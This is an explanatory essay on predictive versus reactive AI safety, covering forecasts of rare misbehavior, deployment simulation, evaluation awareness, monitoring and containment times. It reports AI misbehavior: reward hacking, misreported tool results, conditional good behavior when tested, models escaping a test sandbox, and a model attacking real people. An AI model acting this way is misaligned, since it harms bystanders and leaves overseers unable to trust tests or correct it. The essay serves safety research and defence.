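# AI Safety by Fast Reaction and AI Safety by Prediction

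## Two ways to be safe with a system nobody can fully predict

Developers have two broad ways to keep a new AI model from doing harm. Under a predictive strategy, they use evidence about how the model will behave to decide whether to release it. Under a reactive strategy, they expect problems they didn't predict and rely on detecting, stopping and fixing them.

Suppose a company builds an AI agent, a model that takes actions on a computer as well as answering questions, to tidy the files of small offices. Nobody at the company knows that the agent sometimes deletes old backups to make room when a disk is almost full. With a predictive strategy, the company keeps the agent in-house for two months and runs it in thousands of simulated offices. If some of those offices have almost full disks, the testers see backups vanish, estimate how many customers the fault would affect, and hold the release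 until the developers have fixed it, so no customer loses a backup. If the testers never thought of almost full disks, every customer gets the agent with the fault.

With a reactive strategy, the company releases the same agent in the first week, to one customer in a hundred. Its engineers log every deletion, keep deleted files for thirty days and can switch the agent off everywhere at once. On the second day, the log shows the agent deleting backups. An engineer stops it forty minutes after the first loss, and the company restores the files and adds full-disk cases to its tests. Nobody had to foresee the fault, but the recovery depended on the deleted files still existing. If the agent had also emptied the folder that held them, the company could not have restored them, however quickly it reacted.

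### Why a trained model surprises its makers

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and when it misbehaves they can usually trace the fault to a line. A language model gets its behavior from training. In the process that *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) describes, a neural network takes in text one word at a time and assigns probabilities to the possible next words. Training then adjusts the network slightly so that it gives the actual next word a higher probability in similar contexts. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the developers have a working program that none of them wrote, and they have to find out what it does largely by trying it.

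Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, predict rather well how accurately the model will guess the continuation of an unfinished text. That accuracy correlates with average usefulness across many tasks, but it is a poor guide to any single skill. Bowman notes that a model may consistently fail at a task that another model, trained the same way at five or ten times the scale, does well. On BIG-Bench, a collection of 202 language tasks, larger models did better overall, but performance on individual tasks could rise gradually, jump, stay flat, fall or fluctuate as models grew.

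Ganguli and colleagues (2022) argue in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that the predictable part encourages companies to build larger models quickly, even though the unpredictable part makes it hard to anticipate what those models will do in use. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) treats this combination as a source of risk in its own right. The second International AI Safety Report found that evaluations before deployment still do not always predict behavior in the real world, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

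Chatbots are hard to predict partly because people can type anything into them, while testers try only what occurs to them. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), give two examples of gaps in testing that look obvious in hindsight. The early Bing chatbot, known as "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to continue past a handful of turns. Nobody seems to have tested the Gemini image generator on historical figures.

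The third case is more troubling because the developer did test its system. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant that someone had already begun treating the sepsis. More tests on the same records would not have revealed the problem.

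Rare failures are a separate problem because testing can easily miss them. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of a million. A tester who runs 10,000 conversations has about a 99 percent chance of never seeing it. If ten million people each have one conversation a day with the model, the failure will happen about ten times a day.

Some models can also tell whether they are being evaluated or deployed and change their behavior to match, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release on the same review. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A bridge can't tell that it is being load-tested, and methods borrowed from older branches of engineering don't account for this ability.

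### The reactive cycle

Reaction runs through five steps: detecting, deciding, containing, restoring and learning.

To detect trouble, a developer needs a monitor, meaning a person or program that checks the model's outputs, actions or written reasoning. The detection delay is the time from when a harmful behavior first occurs until it is recognized. Even detection requires some foresight. In the imagined office, somebody had decided in advance to log deletions, and a harm that left no trace in the log could have gone on for months.

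Deciding to stop a product requires someone with the authority to do so, even if it is earning money, and preferably a rule agreed in advance about when to do it. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), warns that without such preparation the people responsible will have the critical conversations for the first time during a crisis. The rule is hard to calibrate because false alarms make people trust it less and press to relax it, while missed alarms let harm accumulate.

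Containing the behavior means switching the model off, or at least removing the ability that is causing damage. This works only if the developer can reach every running copy. The time to contain is the total time spent on detection, decision and execution, from the first occurrence until the behavior stops.

The developer can restore what the model damaged through rollback, which returns the model or the systems it changed to an earlier saved state. This works only if someone saved that state before the trouble began. If an action cannot be erased, such as a payment or a sent message, the developer can only compensate for it with a new action that offsets it, such as a refund.

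In the last step of the cycle, learning, the developer looks for the cause and changes the model, the monitor or the rules so that the same fault does less harm next time. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. It led to new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers, which contain a crash faster because they halt trading automatically, without waiting for anyone to deliberate.

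The label "reactive" is slightly misleading, because almost everything on this list has to be in place before anything goes wrong. Mengesha finds that the safety policies of leading AI developers concentrate on prevention and leave the capacity to respond much less developed. He gives an economic explanation, which is that everybody benefits from readiness, but only some have to slow down or pay for staff and equipment on standby.

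### The predictive sequence

Prediction has fewer steps. The developer tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether to release it. The tests include capability evaluations, which measure whether the model can do something dangerous, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behavior. From the results, the developer estimates how often trouble would occur after release, how bad it would be and how much the planned safeguards would reduce it. To make the decision, the developer compares the estimate with a limit, ideally one set before the results came in.

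Large developers have written such limits down. Mengesha lists Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" risk categories and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one of these thresholds, the developer's policy calls for stricter safeguards and firmly commits the developer to halt or withhold deployment without them.

The step from test results to a risk estimate is the weakest of the three. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar past events, as insurers have for car accidents, or a precise model of the process, as in poker. They see neither for AI risk, and note that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The economist Frank Knight distinguished calculable risk from incalculable uncertainty in 1921. The objection is strongest against estimates for unprecedented disasters.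 It has less force against estimates for the deleted backups, because testers can count the deletions, at least in the kinds of office they thought to simulate.

Tests can themselves cause damage. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that in July 2026, models in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and compromised some systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI was gathering the kind of evidence a predictive strategy depends on, but it also needed detection and containment during the test.

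### Wildavsky's anticipation and resilience

The choice between the two strategies is older than modern AI. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave it its best-known treatment in *Searching for Safety* (1988), a book that covers chemicals, nuclear power and injury law, among other subjects. Its chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience* defines anticipation as control by a central mind that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, for example by forbidding the sale of a drug. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they appear and to learn to bounce back, as in an industry that can create new drugs for new diseases.

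A predictive strategy is anticipation applied to one model. The match between resilience and a reactive strategy is looser, because Wildavsky had whole societies in mind. *Risk and Safety*, a later article he wrote with Adam Wildavsky, lists organizational capacity, knowledge, wealth, energy and communication as the resources resilience draws on, all of them usable against problems nobody expected. A company with an off switch and backups has only a small part of these resources.

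Wildavsky's case for trial and error, as Short (1990) reconstructs it in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, starts from three premises. Uncertainty never disappears entirely. The same acts and objects bring both safety and harm, so banning something dangerous usually removes some protection too. And a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks, because parts that never face danger never learn to handle it. Wildavsky concluded that a policy of "trial without error", which forbids trying anything until it is guaranteed to be harmless, loses both the thing's benefits and the knowledge the trial would have produced. He wanted society to try unknown things in small doses and judge the results by net benefit.

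Wildavsky thought anticipation was the better strategy when people know what will happen, when, how and how much, and then act on that knowledge. Short reads this as requiring both that change be highly predictable and that people know very well what to do about it. If only one requirement is met, Wildavsky still leaned toward resilience, because a confident preventive measure of the wrong kind may do more harm than good. For example, a developer may be sure that its next model will be excellent at finding security holes in software, but have no idea which safeguard would keep criminals from using it. By Wildavsky's rule, that developer should put more of its effort into response. Wildavsky also agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, which matters a good deal for AI because a catastrophe may leave no chance to try again.

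Short accepted much of this but judged that the general preference for resilience rested on assumptions that were "at least questionable, and at worst dangerous." He pointed out that people discovered many hazards through scientific study and careful monitoring, and that some of that monitoring might not have existed if governments had been as passive as Wildavsky wished. Wildavsky also adds up benefits and harms across society and pays little attention to who suffers from other people's errors.

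Another of Wildavsky's own conditions is that spreading risk over many parts protects the whole only if the parts fail independently. Short calls this condition critical, and it seems the most serious one for AI, because every copy of a model has the same parameters, so a fault in one office's agent is present in all the other copies. Developers can still keep the exposure small through staged release, in which they serve a small share of users first and add more only if no trouble appears.

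*Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), a post from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, used Wildavsky's argument against SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the California legislature passed and Governor Newsom vetoed. The post objected that the bill seemed to assume a government committee could choose the proper safety measures in advance. It also called open-source AI a cornerstone of any safety strategy, arguing that parts of a system must face risks. That conclusion is doubtful, because an open release is hard to keep to a small dose of risk. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run it, nobody can recall the copies. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favor resilience themselves, list open releases among the measures that might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever exists.

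### Mixed strategies and the four quantities

No large developer uses only one of these strategies. According to Mengesha, the policies that set limits for release also provide for monitoring after deployment. Legal scholars combine the approaches too. Marchant and Stevens (2017) divide the governance of new technology into two approaches that come before the harm, risk analysis and precaution, and two that come after it, liability and resilience. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) applies this scheme to the labor market. Narayanan and Kapoor also adopt it, but add that resilience belongs partly to both groups because people have to prepare for it in advance.

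So the practical question is where extra time or money does the most good. Mengesha holds that prevention still deserves priority against threats to human existence. But he also argues that even prevention that works 99 percent of the time is unlikely to contain everything, and that developers have neglected response for so long that extra effort there now does more good than extra effort on prevention.

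The answer for a particular model depends on four quantities. The first is the accuracy of prediction, which is the share of the faults that matter, including full disks, that the tests revealed. The second is the time to contain a fault, which was forty minutes for the office agent. The third is the speed at which harm grows. If the agent ruins the backups of three offices an hour, it damages two offices in forty minutes. If the fault can spread between offices and the number affected doubles every five minutes, forty minutes allows eight doublings, and one damaged office becomes 256. The fourth is reversibility. If deleted files stay in a folder for thirty days, the company can restore even 256 offices by copying the files back overnight. Without that folder, a faster reaction can only reduce the number of offices that lose their records for good.

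## How well behavior can be predicted before release

To measure how accurate predictions are, researchers have to write down a forecast and later count what happened. Most safety tests don't produce a forecast that can be checked this way. Red-teaming may show that people can talk a model into giving dangerous advice, but not whether one user in a hundred will succeed or one in ten million. Two groups of researchers, one mostly at Anthropic and the other at OpenAI, have tried to forecast how often such behavior will occur.

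### Learning from near misses

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a tester asks a model 10,000 times, in exactly the same words, how to make a certain poison, and the model refuses 9,990 times and answers ten times. A tester who asked only once would almost certainly have seen a refusal and marked the model as safe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behavior, which they call the query's elicitation probability. In this example it is 0.001.

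Most of the danger in a large release often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. A test set of 1,000 queries probably won't contain the worst query that users will send among their first 100,000. But if the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the set grows, a tester can extend the pattern beyond the test. Jones and colleagues found such a pattern after converting each elicitation probability p into a score:

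ψ = −log(−log p)

The formula uses natural logarithms and always gives a more dangerous query a higher score. It converts a probability of 0.001 to −1.93 and one of 0.5 to 0.37.

The reason to expect regularity comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the share S of queries that score above ψ shrinks in a simple way once ψ is high:

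log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative

The score that only one query in n exceeds has S = 1/n. Putting this into the equation and solving for the score gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

so the top score rises in a straight line with log n, and every tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same amount to it. To make a forecast, the researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and read off the value for a larger n. They give a theoretical reason for choosing the Gumbel family, but it is only suggestive, and the case for the method rests on how well it works.

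Suppose the most dangerous query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 0.1 percent and the most dangerous in a thousand has 0.5 percent. Their scores are −1.93 and −1.67, a rise of about 0.27. Adding the same amount again gives a forecast of 1.7 percent for the most dangerous query in 10,000, and adding it once more gives 4.4 percent for the most dangerous in 100,000, even though the tester may never have seen a harmful answer.

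In the main experiment, the team had a Claude model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these queries and checked them against much larger samples from the same pool. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst query among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sizes and models, 72 percent did. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside that range must have missed by a very wide margin. The method tended to err on the side of caution. It underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

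These are early results on older models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 generations. In most of the experiments, the team took a shortcut and computed the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 75 percent of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

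The larger limitation is that the test queries and the later queries came from the same source. Real attackers change their questions when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a new model. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from earlier use of a developer's products, and OpenAI's researchers did this.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) use a five-step procedure to forecast how a new model will behave. They put the model into conversations people have already had with an older one.

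1. The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the older model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setup as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, counts how often each kind of misbehavior occurs. That share is the forecast.
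5. After release, the same grader counts the same misbehavior in real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the two numbers.

The team applied this to four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 20 categories they tracked, 11 covered content that OpenAI doesn't allow or that may hurt a vulnerable user, such as hateful text or encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine covered mostly misaligned conduct, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing it. The sample excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data.

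The researchers studied the three earlier releases retrospectively, using results that already existed. The GPT-5.4 study was a stricter test. They registered initial forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model came out, then improved the simulation after release and registered revised forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21. The team therefore made the main forecasts without seeing the results, but finished them after the release.

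### How close the forecasts came

A developer deciding on a release may only need to know whether a given problem will get better or worse. OpenAI already judged this with a collection of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with the simulation on cases in which the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 92 percent of these cases, while the difficult prompts got it right in 54 percent, only slightly better than chance.

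The simulation was correct in 12 of 13 cases and the older method in 7. The gap is large, but the sample is small, and only four of the cases come from the blind GPT-5.4 study. Three of the older method's six misses concerned extremist content. No model failed any of the difficult prompts in that category, so the score stayed at zero while the rate in real conversations went up, down and up again. When categories without difficult prompts were included, the simulation was right 84 percent of the time.

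Most forecasts of actual rates were also fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a behavior that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The table shows five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
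|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the kind of warning a predictive strategy needs. Before anyone looked at the real data, the simulation correctly predicted that the model would misreport its tools about three times as often as its predecessor.

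The last row shows the worst prediction, which was for calculator hacking. In this form of reward hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Reward hacking means finding a way to score well in training without doing what the developers wanted. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear in GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. In a product that gives ten million replies a day, the predicted rate would produce 170 cases a day, while the actual rate would produce 3,520.

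The researchers traced most of this error to the simulation setup. When they ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, the simulated rates still differed from the real ones because the software that generated the replies was different from the software behind ChatGPT. They estimate that a perfect copy of the real setup would have reduced the largest error in any category to a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since changed the software, and the next few releases should show whether the estimate holds.

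Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with the simple forecast that every rate would stay where it was with the previous model. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was slightly worse. The team had chosen the scoring rule in advance, and it penalizes a forecast more heavily the less likely the forecast made the observed count. Under this rule, the simulation's big success on tool reports and its big mistake on untrue statements almost canceled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

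The simulation beat a forecast of no change mainly in the categories where rates changed more. Nine of the 20 rates moved by less than a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulation came closer than the no-change forecast in only three of those categories. It came closer in eight of the 11 categories that moved more. This makes the simulation more useful than the overall result suggests, because a developer gains little from a precise forecast that a rate will barely change. But the developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will move, and so can't tell which of the simulation's signals are false.

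All of this concerns misbehavior that somebody had already listed. The third step matters more for the accuracy of prediction, which the office example defined as the share of important faults that testing reveals. The researchers know of only one significant new kind of misalignment that appeared in ChatGPT during the study period, calculator hacking, which arrived with GPT-5.1. When they later ran their auditor on a simulation of that release, it found the problem. This is only one case, however, and the misbehavior was rather common.

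For GPT-5.4, the auditor found nothing new in the real conversations, and the researchers calculated how common a new behavior could be and still be missed. They assumed that the auditor notices any new behavior that occurs at least ten times in the sample of 700,000 conversations. A behavior that occurs about 3 times in 100,000 conversations should appear about 20 times in the sample, and is very unlikely to appear fewer than ten times. So the audit can rule out new faults above roughly that rate. With ten million replies a day, a fault just below that rate could still occur almost 300 times a day.

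### When the model recognizes the test

Any forecast from a test assumes that the model would behave the same way in real use. Evaluation awareness undermines this assumption, and researchers can now measure how common it is. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified between 98.9 and 100 percent of the records from traditional tests as tests. It also classified 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests, mostly ones in which users were trying out the model or doing schoolwork. The signs of a test were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

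A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unasked, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone might be checking or grading it. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12 percent of real conversations and in 62 to 76 percent of the records from two groups of alignment tests.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues formally that tests can fail to distinguish a model that follows its developers' aims everywhere from one that follows them only when it detects a test. If every test contains a cue that the second model can detect, both models produce the same results, and more tests of the same kind will never separate them. Santos-Grueiro trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to behave in this conditional way using ordinary training methods. Passing such tests therefore can't rule out conditional behavior,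 though the argument doesn't establish that real models behave this way.

Replayed conversations remove most of the cues that a model is being tested. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as real ones. A model that can't tell the two apart can't treat them differently, which may be the strongest argument for the method. This argument applies to ordinary conversations, where the vast majority of requests are harmless.

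The problem is harder for dangerous situations, because the situation itself can reveal that it is a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). They built a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and had models do ordinary jobs in it. They then asked several Claude models to distinguish the imitation from records of real work by the researchers' colleagues. The models did little better than guess, and the best was right 62 percent of the time. But when the job gave the model an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research, the models could still identify the tests. Few real users give a model such an opportunity, so a careful imitation of the software doesn't help much.

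Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, GPT-5 and three versions of Claude. In the same scenarios, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7 percent of cases when it answered without written reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3 percent of cases when it reasoned first. A developer who sees good behavior in such a test has to consider that the model may have suspected it was being tested.

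Developers would like to know how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior, but there is little evidence on this. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's report on its recent model Claude Mythos 5.2. Using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the records from an automated audit, compared with 36 percent for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema complains that the report gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made those choices better or worse.

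A model can behave worse when it believes it is being tested. During a test of hacking skills at AISI in July 2026, an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model frequently argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also attacked in many situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Since a model's belief that it is being tested can make results look too bad as well as too good, a developer can't correct for it by marking all test results down by a fixed amount.

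### Failures too rare to sample

Rare failures can escape even a perfectly realistic simulation, just as they escape smaller tests. If a failure occurs at a rate r, the chance that N simulated conversations include at least one case is

1 − (1 − r)^N

If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a developer who simulates one million has a 9.5 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

If one million conversations contain no failure, the developer can still be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about three in a million, which is 30 times the real rate of one in ten million in this example. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure once, the developer would need about 30 million conversations. If it does appear once in the first million, the forecast of one in a million will be ten times too high. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at one in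 200,000 messages and recommends red-teaming and other targeted tests for anything rarer.

This is good enough for most of the 20 categories. A single rude reply does little damage, so the total damage depends on the common cases. But even one failure may be unacceptable if it could help someone kill thousands of people.

A developer can estimate the rates of rarer failures by sampling more heavily from the conversations where it expects them. Suppose it has reason to think that a certain failure happens only in conversations about chemistry, and that these make up one conversation in a thousand. If the failure's overall rate is one in ten million, its rate among chemistry conversations is one in 10,000. If the developer simulates a million chemistry conversations, it should see about a hundred failures, and it can divide the failure rate in that sample by a thousand to get the overall rate.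 Williams and colleagues propose work along these lines for future versions. But the calculation depends on knowing which conversations produce the failure. If it also happens in conversations about cooking, the forecast will be too low, and the developer won't be able to tell from the sample.

The method of Jones and colleagues is another way, since it uses queries that came close to failing as well as those that failed. It requires no guess about the subject, only the assumption that the line stays straight. They tested that assumption on sets up to a thousand times as large as the test set. A developer with 1,000 queries and a billion users would have to extend the line a thousand times further, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

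Neither approach helps with failures that a new ability makes possible. If no earlier model could operate a bank account, no old conversation contains a request to do so, so old conversations, however many there are, would not show what the new model does with the money.

### Testing the model and testing the product

Some researchers doubt that tests of a model can establish safety in use at all. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behavior of a deployed system as

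B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is everything the developer builds around it, such as instructions, memory and tools, and C is the setting, including the users and whoever supervises them. Their example is a medical adviser. One hospital passes a doctor's question about two drugs straight to the model and gets an answer. Another uses the same model with instructions to ask first about the patient's history, allergies and other medicines. The two systems behave differently although M is identical, so a test of M alone cannot tell which of them is safe.

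This argument is hard to fault logically, and it fits earlier experience. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had looked good in testing. The open question is how much S and C matter in practice. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran three models with four different sets of instructions and had trained coders rate the 180 resulting transcripts. When the instructions told the model to help users check its answers, Claude Opus 4.7's score for such help rose from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four sets. The effect of a change to S can therefore depend heavily on the model.

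This supports the equation but does not show that safety tests fail, because help with checking an answer is only one part of safety. The authors' review of 16 widely used tests does not show this either. None of the tests measured such help, but a developer could fill that gap with a new test.

OpenAI's forecasting study provides more direct evidence, and it supports both sides. The error on calculator hacking arose largely because the same model, given the same conversations, behaved differently under different software. Williams and colleagues also tracked misbehavior rates week by week. In a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's life than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed its instructions to the models and made other adjustments during that time, so it is unclear what caused the variation. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that a misbehavior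 rate is a fixed property of a model.

However, Williams and colleagues predicted behavior in use with a median error of 1.5, so it is at least partly predictable. They did this by keeping S and C close to what they would be after release, using real conversations and, as far as they could, the real setup. Vishwarupe and colleagues similarly recommend that testers hold the surroundings fixed and report which configuration they tested. Their claim still holds for tests of a bare model, but it is no reason to give up on testing the whole product.

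Realistic test conditions are much harder to create for agents, because an agent may call hundreds of tools in one job and its next step depends on the files and web pages it finds. Testing an agent with real tools can cause real damage before release, as happened when OpenAI's models broke out of their test and into Hugging Face. Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 records of programming work by OpenAI's employees. At first, a model asked to distinguish real records from simulated ones mistook the simulated record for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services, this rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates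 in the simulation and in its real work. This is a good sign for the simulator, but reproducing the behavior of a model already in use is easier than predicting the behavior of the next one.

### Forecasts that need a history

The best forecasts of how a new model will behave start from conversations with an earlier release. Even a forecast that misbehavior rates will not change requires knowing the earlier model's rates in real use, so a company that had never let the public use a model could not have made either kind of forecast.

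In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried to measure how much less accurate an outsider's forecasts would be. They replaced OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024, and replayed about 100,000 of them with newer models. On average, the forecasts were within a factor of about three of the real rates. In a comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were surprisingly accurate, given how much people's use of chatbots had changed in two or three years.

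The predictions were much less accurate for the six kinds of misbehavior that Sheahan and Carroll consider most typical of agents, such as misreporting what a tool did. The errors for these were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Most of the old conversations are short chats without tools, in which a model has few chances to go wrong in the ways that agents do.

A developer can run into the same difficulty with its own data, because its records show what people asked of the last model, and a more capable model will attract different requests. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has a record of similar past events from which to calculate AI risks. This no longer holds for everyday faults in the next version of a chatbot, because previous versions have provided such a record, but it still holds for the first release of a new kind of agent. The developer has to collect that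 record by letting some people use the agent and watching what it does, so it won't be able to forecast behavior well until the agent's successor.

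## How fast a reaction has to be

When a developer lets people use a new agent and watches what it does, some faults will come to light only by doing damage. The amount of damage depends on the time to contain, T:

T = detection + decision + execution

Suppose that 25 of the 40 minutes in the office example passed before somebody noticed the deletions, 10 were spent deciding what to do and 5 were spent switching the agent off everywhere. An instant off switch would save only 5 minutes, while better logging could save up to 25.

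A developer can measure T before a real incident. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends fire drills in which staff cause a safe incident, such as an agent stuck in a loop, and time how long they take to stop it. It also recommends that developers report the slowest drills as well as the median.

### Steady harm and harm that doubles

If a fault does harm at a steady rate, the total is simple to calculate:

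loss = rate × T

A company that reacts twice as fast loses half as much. But some harms feed on themselves. A stolen password may open an account that contains more passwords, or a malicious message may make every agent that reads it send it on. If the harm starts at H₀ and doubles every d hours, then after T hours it has reached

H(T) = H₀ × 2^(T/d)

Setting H(T) equal to L, the most harm the company is willing to accept, and solving for T gives the longest reaction it can afford:

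T_max = d × log₂(L / H₀)

The table shows what happens if a team needs 72 hours to react, perhaps because the trouble began on a Friday evening. The last column assumes that the company can accept 1,000 times the starting harm. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Doubling time d | Growth in 72 hours | Longest tolerable T |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 8 times | 10 days |
| 12 hours | 64 times | 5 days |
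| 6 hours | 4,096 times | 60 hours |
| 3 hours | 16.8 million times | 30 hours |

The same team is comfortably fast enough if the harm doubles every day, but too slow if it doubles every six hours. At that faster rate, accepting ten times as much harm gives the team only 20 more hours to react. Cutting the reaction time from 72 hours to 48 reduces steady harm by a third, but it reduces harm that doubles every six hours by a factor of 16.

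The slowest drills also matter because harm can keep doubling until an incident is contained. If a team contains nine incidents in forty minutes each and a tenth, on a Sunday night, in ten hours, its median containment time is forty minutes. But if the harm doubles every hour, it grows 1.6 times in each of the nine quick incidents and 1,024 times in the slow one, so the slow one causes almost all the damage.

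Real growth slows as fewer potential victims remain, so the formula overestimates harm in the later stages. It also assumes that d stays constant, which may not hold if what grows is AI capability itself.

Two decades ago, internet worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, forced network engineers to work out how fast they had to react. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, reports that the Code-Red worms of 2001 infected hundreds of thousands of machines in a very short time because so many machines had the same vulnerability. Copies of an AI model also share their faults. CAIDA's *Fundamental Limits*, a set of slides from a group that studies internet traffic, gives the required reaction time as 20 minutes for defenders who block infected machines and two hours for those who block the worm's content. The slides conclude that defenders need automation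 and that future worms could easily spread too fast for any feasible reaction. They also suggest installing content filters before a worm exists, which requires predicting what to filter.

### Waiting for the first catch

Detection is often the longest of the three delays, and a developer can estimate it in advance. Suppose, as an illustration, that people have ten million conversations a day with a model and that it fails in one out of 100,000, or 100 times a day. The developer reviews a random 1 percent of the conversations with a monitor whose recall is 50 percent, meaning that it recognizes half the failures it sees. On average the monitor catches

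100 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5 failures a day

so the first catch takes two days on average, after about 200 failures. If the monitor reads every conversation instead, it catches 50 failures a day. The first catch then takes about 29 minutes on average, after about two failures.

In general, with N conversations a day, a failure rate r, a reviewed share c and a recall q, the averages are

days until the first catch = 1 / (N × r × c × q)

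failures until the first catch = 1 / (c × q)

The second formula contains neither N nor r. A rarer failure takes longer to catch, but the number of failures before the monitor catches one stays the same. The developer can reduce that number only by reviewing more conversations or by reviewing them better. In this example, reviewing more helps far more, since perfect recall would cut the 200 failures to 100 and full coverage would cut them to 2.

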